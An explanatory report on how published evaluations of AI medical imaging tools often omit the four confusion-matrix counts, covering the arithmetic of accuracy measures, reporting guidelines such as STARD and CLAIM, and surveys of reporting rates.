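# Missing confusion-matrix counts in published evaluations of AI imaging tools, and how to judge accuracy without them

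## The four counts behind sensitivity and specificity

A diagnostic accuracy study measures how well a test separates people who have a disease from people who do not. To evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) tool that reads X-rays, MRI scans or other medical images, investigators run it on a set of images, establish the true diagnosis for each case by some other means, and compare the results. The comparison yields four counts: diseased cases the tool caught, diseased cases it missed, healthy cases it flagged by mistake, and healthy cases it correctly cleared. Almost every accuracy figure in the published paper is a ratio of these counts. Many papers report the ratios but omit some or all of the counts, so readers cannot check the arithmetic or tell whether a high percentage rests on ten patients or a thousand.

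*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), the standard checklist for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies, calls the test under evaluation the index test, and the best available method of establishing whether the disease is present the reference standard. In imaging research the reference standard may be a biopsy, a period of follow-up or a fuller scan. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that used brain MRI taken without a contrast agent to predict whether the patient had tumour tissue that would "enhance", or light up, once the agent was given. The reference standard was scans taken with the agent. Strictly, a "gold standard" is a reference standard free of error. Few reference standards meet that definition, so the "true" diagnosis in a study, which is whatever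 the reference standard gave, may be wrong.

An AI tool usually produces a score for each case, and scores above a chosen threshold count as positive while those below count as negative. Lowering the threshold reduces missed disease but increases false alarms. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial built on constructed data, applies several thresholds to the same scores for 2,000 cases, 200 of them diseased. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier missed 36 diseased cases and raised 108 false alarms. At 0.28, it missed 10 and raised 348. Each set of counts therefore applies to only one threshold. The AUC, the area under the curve of sensitivity against false-positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, and the four counts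 cannot be calculated from it.

The four counts are true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). They form a two-by-two table of the tool's results against the reference standard. Machine-learning papers call this table a confusion matrix. In a worked example from Baygin and colleagues, 1,000 patients have one chest scan each, and 100 of them have the disease.

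| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool positive | TP = 80 | FP = 90 | 170 |
| Tool negative | FN = 20 | TN = 810 | 830 |
| Total | P = 100 | N = 900 | 1,000 |

The bottom row holds the class totals, P = TP + FN and N = FP + TN. Depending on the study, a "case" may be a patient, a scan, a single image, a lesion or even a pixel. This choice, called the unit of analysis, changes every number in the table. Some cases fit none of the four cells because the scan is unreadable or the result is neither positive nor negative. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, cite frequencies of up to 40% for indeterminate results with some tests, and warn that ignoring these results can bias the estimates if they do not occur at random.

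### Which counts each measure needs

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example | Counts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% | TP, FN |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 810 / 900 = 90% | TN, FP |
| Positive predictive value (PPV, precision) | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 170 = 47.1% | TP, FP |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 810 / 830 = 97.6% | TN, FN |
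| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (P + N) | 890 / 1,000 = 89% | all four |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 270 = 59.3% | TP, FP, FN |
| Prevalence | P / (P + N) | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | all four, or P and N |

Sensitivity and PPV have the same numerator, 80, but sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool caught, while PPV is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. A paper that reports 170 flagged scans, 80 of them confirmed, gives readers enough to calculate PPV. They cannot calculate sensitivity without FN, the 20 missed cases among the 830 scans the tool did not flag, or specificity without TN.

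The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number and does not use TN. Baygin and colleagues held TP at 90, FN at 10 and FP at 10 while raising TN from 0 to 10,000, and F1 stayed at 0.900. Specificity calculated from these counts rises from 0% to 99.9%. Readers therefore cannot calculate specificity from a paper that reports only precision, recall and F1.

With the class totals in hand the position is much better. Sensitivity and specificity, together with P and N, fix the whole table:

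- TP = sensitivity × P = 0.80 × 100 = 80, and FN = P − TP = 20
- TN = specificity × N = 0.90 × 900 = 810, and FP = N − TN = 90

Reviewers working on *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a systematic review of AI tools that classify children's breath sounds, used this arithmetic where a study omitted its table, and found that many studies gave too little even for that. (Rounding in the published percentages can leave some slack in the result.)

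Without the totals, many different tables fit the same sensitivity and specificity. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients instead of 100 and 900, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity gives TP 80, FN 20, FP 10 and TN 90. Its PPV is 80/90, or 88.9%, compared with slightly under 50% in the first example, where sensitivity and specificity were the same.

### Why the denominator matters

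A percentage also conceals how much evidence stands behind it. A test set is a sample, and another sample of patients would give a somewhat different sensitivity. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For a proportion p observed in n independent cases, the Wilson interval runs between

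(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Suppose a tool catches 8 of 10 diseased cases. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, the formula gives a midpoint of 0.717 and a half-width of 0.227, so the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. That range is compatible with a tool that misses half of all diseased cases and with one that misses about 6%. If the tool catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%, but the paper's abstract would still report a sensitivity of 80%.

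The n in the formula is the denominator of each measure, P for sensitivity and N for specificity, which is easy to overlook when a paper emphasises the size of its whole test set. In the example of 1,000 scans, the specificity of 90% is based on 900 cases and has an interval of roughly 88% to 92%, much narrower than the one around sensitivity. The brain-tumour study had the opposite imbalance. Of the 1,109 imaging studies in its test set, 992 contained enhancing tumour and 117 did not. Ruffle and colleagues report a sensitivity of 91.5% with an interval of 89.9% to 93.1%, and a specificity of 74.4% with an interval of 66.7% to 82.5%. The second interval is about five times as wide as the first.

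Sensitivity estimates are least certain for rare findings. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) drew on several large collections of X-rays, but some findings had only 3 to 21 positive examinations in a collection. A tool that caught all three of three positives would have a sensitivity of 100%, with a Wilson interval from 44% to 100%. Baygin and colleagues calculate that estimating a proportion of 95% to within two percentage points requires 480 cases. For sensitivity, all 480 must have the disease, which at 10% prevalence means a test set of 4,800 patients.

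All this assumes that the cases are independent, but several images of one patient are not. Baygin and colleagues built a data set of 700 segments from 10 participants, and a classifier was right on 85.7% of them. Treating the segments as independent gives an interval of 82.9% to 88.1%. Resampling whole participants gives 67.7% to 91.6%, which better reflects the uncertainty. A reader who knows only the number of images may therefore greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

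Papers often omit confidence intervals as well. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) surveyed 221 papers on segmentation (outlining structures in an image) from the 2023 MICCAI conference, a major venue for medical image computing, and found only one that reported them. The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to supply confidence intervals when they submit an AI device for approval, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). Omitting the intervals does little harm if a paper gives the counts, since anyone can quickly calculate a basic interval from them. A percentage reported with neither counts nor an interval is weak evidence.

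### What prevalence does to PPV and accuracy

Sensitivity looks only at diseased cases and specificity only at healthy ones, so neither changes merely because a study includes more of one group. PPV mixes the two groups. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the formula for any prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

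Among the 1,000 scans, the odds of disease before the test are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A positive result is eight times as likely in a diseased patient as in a healthy one (80% against 10%), a ratio known as the positive likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 8 to 9 after a positive result, which is a PPV of 8/17, or 47.1%. The ratio comes from the tool but the starting odds come from the population, so if the disease is very rare, most positive results are false even when the ratio is large.

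With sensitivity held at 80% and specificity at 90%, 10,000 patients would divide as follows.

| Prevalence | TP | FP | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47.1% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% | 89.9% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% | 90.0% |

As disease becomes rarer, PPV falls sharply while accuracy slowly rises. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence, so at low prevalence it is close to specificity and missed cases barely affect it. Among 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence, a rule that never calls disease is right about all 9,900 healthy patients and wrong about all 100 sick ones, for an accuracy of 99%. Baygin and colleagues compared this rule with a screening model that caught 80 of the 100 sick patients and had a specificity of 95%. The model's accuracy was 94.9%, so a ranking by accuracy would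 put the useless rule first. Balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of sensitivity and specificity, ranks the model first, with 87.5% against 50% for the rule.

The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* reproduces a table from the Million Women Study, in which 122,355 women had a mammogram and 726 were diagnosed with breast cancer within the following year. Mammography gave 629 true positives, 97 false negatives, 3,885 false positives and 117,744 true negatives. From these four counts, a reader can calculate that sensitivity was 86.6% and specificity 96.8%, but the positive predictive value was only 13.9%. Accuracy was 96.7%, lower than the 99.4% that would result from declaring every woman healthy.

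Test sets for AI tools often have a much higher proportion of cases with disease than a clinic would see, because investigators need enough positive cases to measure sensitivity. This is reasonable, but it inflates the PPV. In the brain-tumour study, 89% of the test cases had enhancing tumour, and at that prevalence the reported sensitivity and specificity imply a PPV of 96.8%. At a prevalence of 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity imply a PPV of 28.4%.

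*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition designed around this problem. Eleven teams submitted tools for spotting early cancerous change in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet in which such change is rare. The organisers had 23,176 images without it and 3,232 with it, and repeatedly resampled the second group so that images without it outnumbered those with it by 100 to 1. Several tools separated the two groups well overall, but for most of them PPV stayed low. At 100 to 1, a tool that catches 90% of the abnormal images needs a specificity of 99.1% for just half of its alarms to be right.

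Recalculating PPV for a new prevalence assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. Cohen and colleagues describe exercise tests for coronary artery disease whose sensitivity was 39% in patients with one diseased vessel, 58% with two and 77% with three. A hospital that sees mostly advanced disease would measure a higher sensitivity than a screening clinic using the same test. The recalculated PPV is therefore still an approximation, though a better guide than the published one, and its accuracy depends on how closely the patients in the study resemble those in the clinic.

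## What reporting guidelines ask authors to publish

Readers can do these calculations only if the authors print the four counts, or figures from which the counts can be worked out. Reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper on a given type of study should contain, are meant to ensure that they do. Panels of researchers and journal editors write the guidelines, usually with a longer document that explains each item. STARD 2015 (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) has 30 items and covers accuracy studies of any medical test. More than 300 journals endorse it, according to *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*, a page from the EQUATOR Network, which keeps the main library of such guidelines. Bossuyt and colleagues describe the list as a minimum set of items. Six of them, numbers 12, 15, 16, 19, 23 and 24, largely determine what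 a reader can learn about the two-by-two table.

### Item 23: the table itself

Under item 23, authors should cross-tabulate the index test results "(or their distribution)" against those of the reference standard. In the official explanation of the checklist, Cohen and colleagues illustrate the item with a study of whether pain on driving over speed bumps indicates appendicitis. Of 64 patients, 34 had appendicitis, and 33 of those felt the pain. Of the 30 without appendicitis, 21 felt it and 9 did not. From these counts, a reader can calculate that sensitivity was 97.1%, specificity 30.0% and prevalence 53%. The reader can also see that the test missed only one patient with appendicitis, and that one more miss would have lowered sensitivity to 94.1%.

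Cohen and colleagues give several reasons for the item. With the table, readers can recalculate every measure of accuracy as well as prevalence, which is useful because sensitivity and specificity may vary with it. Other researchers can run further analyses or pool the study's results with others in a meta-analysis. Cohen and colleagues also prefer actual numbers to percentages, because authors' mistakes in calculating sensitivity and specificity "are not rare".

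That preference appears only in the explanation. The checklist line does not mention counts, so a table of percentages satisfies its wording. For the 1,000 chest scans, such a table would show 80% and 20% in the column for patients with the disease, and 10% and 90% in the column for those without. These percentages would add no information beyond the sensitivity and specificity already in the abstract.

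The words "or their distribution" leave a wider gap. Bossuyt and colleagues point out that for tests with continuous results, a split into positive and negative may not always be appropriate. This applies to most AI tools, which produce a score. A distribution can even be more useful than a single two-by-two table, provided that it consists of counts. The constructed data from Baygin and colleagues, with 200 diseased and 1,800 healthy cases, would look like this in three bands of scores:

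| Tool's score | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 164 | 108 |
| 0.28 to 0.5 | 26 | 240 |
| Below 0.28 | 10 | 1,452 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives TP 164, FN 36, FP 108 and TN 1,692. A threshold of 0.28 gives TP 190, FN 10, FP 348 and TN 1,452. Three rows therefore give two complete 2×2 tables, and each additional band would add another.

Many papers instead plot the scores as two smooth curves, one for diseased and one for healthy cases, scaled to the same area. The plot shows how far the groups overlap but contains no counts. A paper that prints this plot and an AUC with its confidence interval meets the wording of items 23 and 24 without including a two-by-two table. When the STARD group revised the list, it considered an item that would have closed part of this gap by requiring authors to state the cut-offs for continuous tests when they report an AUC. *Updating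 standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* (Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the proposal did not win a majority in the group's second survey, and the final list has no separate item on it.

### What the neighbouring items add

Under item 12, authors should define the cut-off, justify it, and state whether they chose it before seeing the results. Readers need the cut-off to know which confusion matrix the counts belong to, and the timing to judge how far to trust them. Investigators who try many cut-offs on the test data and keep the best one tend to report accuracy that later studies cannot reproduce, especially if the test set is small. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a bowel-cancer screening study that used a cut-off of 50 ng/ml because the Dutch screening programme was expected to use it.

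The second half of item 12 covers the reference standard's cut-off, which sets the class totals. If a study counts bowel growths of 6 mm or larger as disease, raising the limit to 10 mm would move some patients from P to N and change all four cells, even though the tool's output stayed the same.

Since its 2015 revision, STARD has called for a flow diagram in every paper (item 19), showing the number of people at each stage and why some dropped out. Cohen and colleagues recommend that the diagram also include the four counts, because it then shows which denominator belongs to each percentage. In their example, researchers invited 360 people and 229 completed the study, so a reader who took 360 as the size of the test set would get every count wrong. The number of people in the diagram's last stage should equal the total of the two-by-two table. If the table has far more cases than the diagram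 has people, the authors have probably counted images or lesions. No item in STARD 2015 requires authors to name the unit of analysis, so this comparison may be the only clue.

Under items 15 and 16, authors report how they handled indeterminate results and missing data. A sentence such as "we excluded unreadable scans" satisfies item 15 without revealing how many there were. The explanation also encourages authors to report how often indeterminate results occurred and why. Cohen and colleagues describe two calculations that show how much these results could matter. In the worst case, authors count every indeterminate result as an error, meaning a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive otherwise. In the best case, they count every one as correct. Readers can do these calculations only if the paper gives the number of indeterminate results separately for patients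 with and without the disease, which neither item requires.

Item 24 covers the accuracy estimates and their precision, usually 95% confidence intervals, and does not replace item 23. Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a passage from a study of MRI for lung scarring: 46 patients had scarring on CT, sensitivity was 89%, specificity 91%, PPV 93% and NPV 86%, each with an interval. Although this is good reporting by the standard of most papers, the passage does not state how many patients had no scarring, and the four percentages fit a table with 30, 31 or 32 true negatives equally well.

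### STARD-AI

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is the AI counterpart to STARD 2015, and appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 15 September 2025. The EQUATOR Network's library lists it as a guideline for the whole report of a study. While STARD-AI was still in preparation, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) described its scope as studies of the diagnostic accuracy of an AI-based test, which is the kind of paper this report covers. Patrick Bossuyt, David Moher and Robert Golub co-wrote both STARD-AI and STARD 2015.

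Years earlier, Korevaar and colleagues had set out the STARD group's policy that an extension should modify or add to individual items, or interpret them for a particular field, but should not replace STARD as a whole. If STARD-AI follows that policy, AI studies should still report the cross tabulation in item 23. Authors who published before September 2025 could not have used STARD-AI, so it is fairer to judge their papers against STARD 2015.

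### CLAIM, TRIPOD+AI and the abstract

Medical imaging researchers have also had their own checklist since 2020. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) is the current version and has 44 items. According to the explanation of item 39, authors reporting any classification task should "provide a confusion matrix that shows tallies for predicted versus actual categories". This is stricter than STARD, which allows a distribution instead of counts. However, the checklist that authors fill in describes item 39 only as "Failure analysis of incorrectly classified cases", with a choice of Yes, No or Not Applicable. An author who works from the checklist alone could print three misread scans, comment on each, and tick Yes without giving a confusion matrix.

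Unlike STARD, CLAIM has no item on the threshold that turns scores into positive and negative calls, and none on indeterminate results. In CLAIM, Tejani and colleagues discourage the word "validation" and recommend "internal testing" and "external testing" instead. In machine learning, "validation" often means adjusting a model on data set aside for that purpose, but a doctor may take it to mean a test on new patients. A reader who finds a two-by-two table for a "validation set" should check whether the developers chose the threshold on those same cases. If they did, the counts probably make the tool look more accurate than it is.

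TRIPOD+AI applies to prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a condition or will develop one, so it can cover an imaging tool that reports a probability of cancer. None of its 27 main items requires a two-by-two table. Item 20a requires "the number of participants with and without the outcome", which for a diagnostic tool means P and N, but authors need not report the sensitivity and specificity that would turn those totals into a full table. Item 23a covers "model performance estimates with confidence intervals", and Collins and colleagues list discrimination (usually the AUC), calibration (whether the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies) and clinical utility as examples of performance. A paper could therefore follow TRIPOD+AI closely and report P, N and an AUC but no two-by-two table. Item 15, on thresholds, applies only to studies that develop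 a model, so it would not require a hospital testing a tool it has bought to state the threshold.

Abstracts have their own reporting checklists. Many people read only the abstract, and Cohen and colleagues note that some clinical decisions may rest on it when the full paper is unavailable. *STARD for Abstracts* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2017) lists 11 items, including the number of participants with and without the condition and the accuracy estimates with their precision, but not the four confusion-matrix counts. The omission matters little if the abstract gives sensitivity and specificity, because readers can then rebuild the counts from the two totals. However, only 74 of 184 AI abstracts in *Artificial intelligence abstracts from the European Congress of Radiology* gave those totals. TRIPOD+AI has a similar checklist for abstracts, which includes the number of participants and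 of outcome events.

Even guideline writers can overlook these totals. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* (Pigg, Nagendrababu and colleagues, 2024) adapts STARD for research on root canal treatment and keeps the item on numbers with and without the condition. Its first example for that item is an abstract that reports accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values to three decimal places. The quoted passage omits confidence intervals and the number of teeth with the condition.

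| | STARD 2015 | CLAIM 2024 | TRIPOD+AI | STARD for Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four counts | Item 23, but a distribution will do | Only in the explanation of item 39 | No item | No item |
| P and N | Follow from a table of counts | Follow from the confusion matrix | Item 20a | Included |
| Threshold | Item 12 | No item | Item 15, development studies only | No item |
| Indeterminate results | Item 15 | No item | No item | No item |
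| Missing data | Item 16 | Item 12 | Item 11 | No item |
| Confidence intervals | Item 24 | Items 29 and 38 | Item 23a | Included |

### A complete table can still be wrong

All these guidelines concern what authors disclose. The EQUATOR Network warns that readers can use STARD to judge whether a paper is well reported but not whether the study was well designed, and recommends appraisal tools such as QUADAS-2 for judging design. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* (Korevaar, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) lists the four areas that QUADAS-2 covers: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and the flow of patients and timing of the tests.

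An example with an imperfect reference standard shows why the distinction matters. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients really have the disease, and the tool catches 80 of them and raises 90 false alarms. The investigators have no biopsies, so their reference standard is one radiologist's reading of the same scans, and the radiologist misses 20 of the 100.

If the radiologist misses the same 20 faint cases as the tool, the study records those patients as healthy. The published table then has TP 80, FN 0, FP 90 and TN 830, and sensitivity appears to be 100%. If the radiologist instead misses 20 patients whom the tool caught, the study counts those detections as false positives. The table then has TP 60, FN 20, FP 110 and TN 810, and sensitivity appears to be 75%. Both tables are complete and add up to 1,000, but neither gives the true sensitivity of 80%. The first error is more worrying because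 a person and a tool looking at the same image may well miss the same faint signs.

STARD requires authors to describe the reference standard and give their reasons for choosing it. A paper that does so can still satisfy STARD even if its reference standard was one radiologist's reading. Authors should also state whether the people who applied the reference standard had seen the tool's results. Cohen and colleagues warn that if they had, those results may have guided the final diagnosis, which would make the reported accuracy too high. Readers could not detect this bias from the confusion-matrix counts alone.

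### What a sufficient report looks like

The table below shows what the paper on the 1,000 chest scans could include. The threshold, reference standard and exclusions are invented for illustration.

| Element | Entry in the paper |
|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Patient, with one chest scan each |
| Threshold | Score above 0.40 is positive; chosen on separate data before the test |
| Reference standard | A fuller scan within 7 days, read by two radiologists without access to the tool's result |
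| Eligible patients | 1,050 |
| Excluded | 30: no reference standard for 18 (tool positive in 3, negative in 15); first scan lost for 12 |
| Indeterminate | 20 scans the tool could not read: 4 with disease, 16 without |
| Class totals | P = 100, N = 900 |
| Counts | TP = 80, FN = 20, FP = 90, TN = 810 |
| Sensitivity | 80/100 = 80.0% (95% interval 71.1% to 86.7%) |
| Specificity | 810/900 = 90.0% (87.9% to 91.8%) |
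| PPV at 10% prevalence | 80/170 = 47.1% (39.7% to 54.5%) |
| NPV at 10% prevalence | 810/830 = 97.6% (96.3% to 98.4%) |
| Unreadable scans counted as errors | Sensitivity 80/104 = 76.9%, specificity 810/916 = 88.4% |

A reader can check most of this in a minute or two. Subtracting the 30 exclusions and 20 unreadable scans from the 1,050 eligible patients leaves 1,000, which matches both P + N and the sum of the four counts. Because the unreadable scans are reported separately for patients with and without the disease, the reader can also calculate the best case, in which all of them are counted as correct. Sensitivity is then 84/104, or 80.8%, and specificity is 826/916, or 90.2%. Sensitivity varies by about four percentage points depending on how the unreadable scans are counted, much less than the width of its confidence interval.

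Several entries go beyond the wording of STARD 2015: the unit of analysis, the counts as whole numbers, the disease status of patients with unreadable scans, and the tool's results for the 18 patients without a reference standard. They take up very little room, and both CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI allow authors to put such details in a supplement when a journal's word limit is tight.

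## How often published studies leave the counts out

Few published papers contain everything in that table, and the four counts are among the entries most often missing. Surveys that score papers against STARD show that roughly one in ten to one in five papers in radiology journals print the two-by-two table. A paper that omits it may still give enough figures for a reader to rebuild it. Meta-analyses, which need the four counts from each study, show that the table can be rebuilt for somewhat more than half of studies in AI research.

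### How many papers print the table

Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, scored 114 diagnostic accuracy studies from European Radiology, 42 from 2015 and 72 from 2019. The journal began encouraging authors to follow STARD in mid-2017. Two reviewers read each paper independently and gave a point for every item they judged adequate. Only 18 of the 114 papers (16%) earned the point for item 23, the cross tabulation, with 4 of 42 earning it in 2015 and 14 of 72 in 2019. The share doubled, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in samples this small (p is about 0.16 in a simple comparison of the two proportions).

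Much the same team then studied the journal *Radiology*, which went further by making reporting checklists compulsory for all original research in February 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, found the cross tabulation in 2 of 39 papers from 2015 and 3 of 27 from 2019. The results for the other items related to the counts were very different.

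| STARD item | European Radiology 2015 (42 papers) | European Radiology 2019 (72) | Radiology 2015 (39) | Radiology 2019 (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross tabulation (23) | 4 (10%) | 14 (19%) | 2 (5%) | 3 (11%) |
| Accuracy with its precision (24) | 21 (50%) | 47 (65%) | 37 (95%) | 27 (100%) |
| Flow diagram (19) | 9 (21%) | 36 (50%) | 15 (38%) | 26 (96%) |
| Cut-off of the index test (12) | 19 (45%) | 35 (49%) | 23 (59%) | 19 (70%) |
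| Indeterminate results (15) | 7 (17%) | 4 (6%) | 11 (28%) | 6 (22%) |
| Missing data (16) | 12 (29%) | 18 (25%) | 12 (31%) | 6 (22%) |

By 2019 every sampled paper in Radiology gave accuracy estimates with their precision, and all but one had a flow diagram. Despite this care, 24 of the 27 papers earned no point for the confusion-matrix table. Reporting of indeterminate results and missing data, which readers need to tell whether the counts cover every patient, declined slightly in both journals.

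The figures for item 23 probably overstate how much information is missing. A paper that gives sensitivity as 80/100 and specificity as 810/900 has supplied all four counts, but a reviewer looking for a cross tabulation might well withhold the point. Neither survey shows how many papers this affected. Scoring also involves judgement, and the reviewers' agreement across all items was 0.58 for European Radiology and 0.70 for Radiology, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

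Both surveys excluded studies that developed an algorithm or model, so they describe radiology accuracy research in general and provide little direct evidence about AI. No one seems to have counted how often studies across AI imaging print two-by-two tables. The closest evidence is a review of reviews, *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, in which Koçak and colleagues (2025) collected item-by-item CLAIM scores for 421 studies from 15 earlier reviews. The median study met 68% of the applicable items. At least half of the studies lacked accuracy estimates with their precision, and at least half lacked a failure analysis of wrongly classified cases. CLAIM's explanation links failure analysis to the confusion matrix, but the item is only a hint about whether the table was printed. A study can meet it without a matrix, and one with a full matrix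 might fail it by not discussing the errors.

Reviews of single diseases come a little closer to an answer. In *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies*, Bhandari, Scott and colleagues (2023) scored 138 papers on gliomas, a common type of brain tumour. They report that about 3% of authors used a confusion matrix to account for their model's failures, which would be about four papers. This may understate how many papers printed a matrix, since the group was assessing failure analysis and might not have credited one printed without comment. Another 25 of the papers predicted survival, which gives a two-by-two table only after a cut-off in time is chosen.

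*AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues, 2025) assessed 325 studies and found that on average they met 53% of the CLAIM items on model performance. It gives no separate figure for confusion matrices. Only 8% of the studies explained how they had handled missing data (about 1% among the glioma papers), and only 5 of the 325 had made their data available. Readers can therefore rarely compute missing counts from the underlying cases.

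### How many tables readers can rebuild

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu and colleagues, 2019) covers 82 studies published up to June 2019 on deep learning, the type of machine learning behind most recent imaging tools. Liu and colleagues found enough data in 69 of the studies (84%) to construct two-by-two tables, but still described poor reporting as prevalent.

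Most later reviews recovered a smaller share. In *Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image-Based Hepatocellular Carcinoma Diagnosis*, a review of tools for detecting the main form of liver cancer, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2023) could build tables for 30 of 48 studies. They had included only studies that reported the table itself or results such as sensitivity and specificity. If the other 18 studies gave both percentages, they probably lacked the class totals.

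McGenity, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, reviewed 100 studies of AI tools that read scanned microscope slides. They could pool 48, even after writing to authors for missing data and calculating what they could from other measures. They attribute the shortfall to deficient reporting, but part of it has another cause, because they also had to leave out studies that only distinguished one disease from another and so had no negative cases to count.

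Three reviews from the summer of 2026 show that the problem persists:

- Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Deep Learning in Classifying Age-Related Macular Degeneration From Images*, covered an eye disease that damages central vision, with a search updated in April 2026. They excluded 32 papers for incomplete counts. Among the 28 studies they kept, most did not print a full two-by-two table.
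- Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based methods in diagnosing cardiac amyloidosis*, reviewed 30 studies of a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. Most of these also lacked the table, and the reviewers rebuilt it from other figures. Six studies gave results only for the cases used to train the model, and in two more the case numbers were insufficient for a table. Some of the models used electrocardiograms or clinical data instead of images.
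- Long, Zeng and Qiu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in endoscopic prediction of submucosal invasion in gastric neoplasms*, looked at tools that judge from endoscopy images how deeply a stomach tumour has grown. They rebuilt tables for seven of eight studies.

| Subject of the review | Relevant studies | Usable tables | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disease, to June 2019 | 82 | 69 | 84% |
| Liver cancer, 2023 | 48 | 30 | 63% |
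| Digital pathology, 2024 | 100 | 48 | 48% |
| Macular degeneration, 2026 | 57 | 25 | 44% |
| Cardiac amyloidosis, 2026 | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| Stomach tumours, 2026 | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The 57 papers in the macular degeneration row are those from the database search that were on the right topic and of the right type. They include the 32 excluded for incomplete counts and the 25 kept. The other three of the 28 came from reference lists and similar sources. The 22 in the amyloidosis row is based on the assumption that the six studies with only training results and the two with insufficient case numbers were different studies.

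Much of the spread in the last column comes from the stage at which reviewers required usable data. Zhu and colleagues required it for inclusion, so all 28 of their included studies yielded tables, a success rate of 100%. Counting the papers they turned away lowers the rate to 44%. Long and colleagues also required extractable data for inclusion, and they rejected 65 of the 73 papers they read in full, for various reasons. Their figure of seven out of eight therefore overstates how often usable data are available. The apparent decline since 2019 can't be read as a trend, because the reviews cover different diseases and have different entry rules.

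Together, the five later reviews obtained 132 usable tables from 243 relevant studies, or 54%. This figure is crude, and a large part of it comes from the pathology review. Still, a reader who picks an AI imaging paper at random might reasonably expect roughly even odds of recovering the four counts, and much lower odds of finding them in a table.

### Why authors leave the counts out

One common explanation for the missing counts is that machine-learning researchers tend to summarise a model by its accuracy, F1 score or AUC. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) provides some direct evidence for this. It examined 51 abstracts from two conferences held in 2019. Overall accuracy was the most common measure, given in 30 abstracts, followed by AUC and specificity (11 each) and sensitivity (10). F1 was not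 among the four most common. The abstracts used 30 different measures, and 28 abstracts gave the numbers of participants with and without the condition.

At most 10 of the 51 abstracts could therefore have reported both sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy cannot replace them, because an accuracy of 89% on the 1,000 chest scans could mean 20 missed cases and 90 false alarms, or 100 missed cases and 10 false alarms.

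The glioma papers provide weaker support. Those in computer science journals met an average of 16 of the 42 CLAIM items, compared with 21 for those in medical journals, but these averages cover overall reporting and do not show how often each group left out the confusion matrix.

The surveys of European Radiology and Radiology are evidence against machine-learning habits being the main reason papers omit the table. They excluded studies that developed algorithms, and most of the remaining papers still failed item 23. The habit of reporting accuracy or AUC alone better explains why many AI tables cannot be rebuilt than why they are not published.

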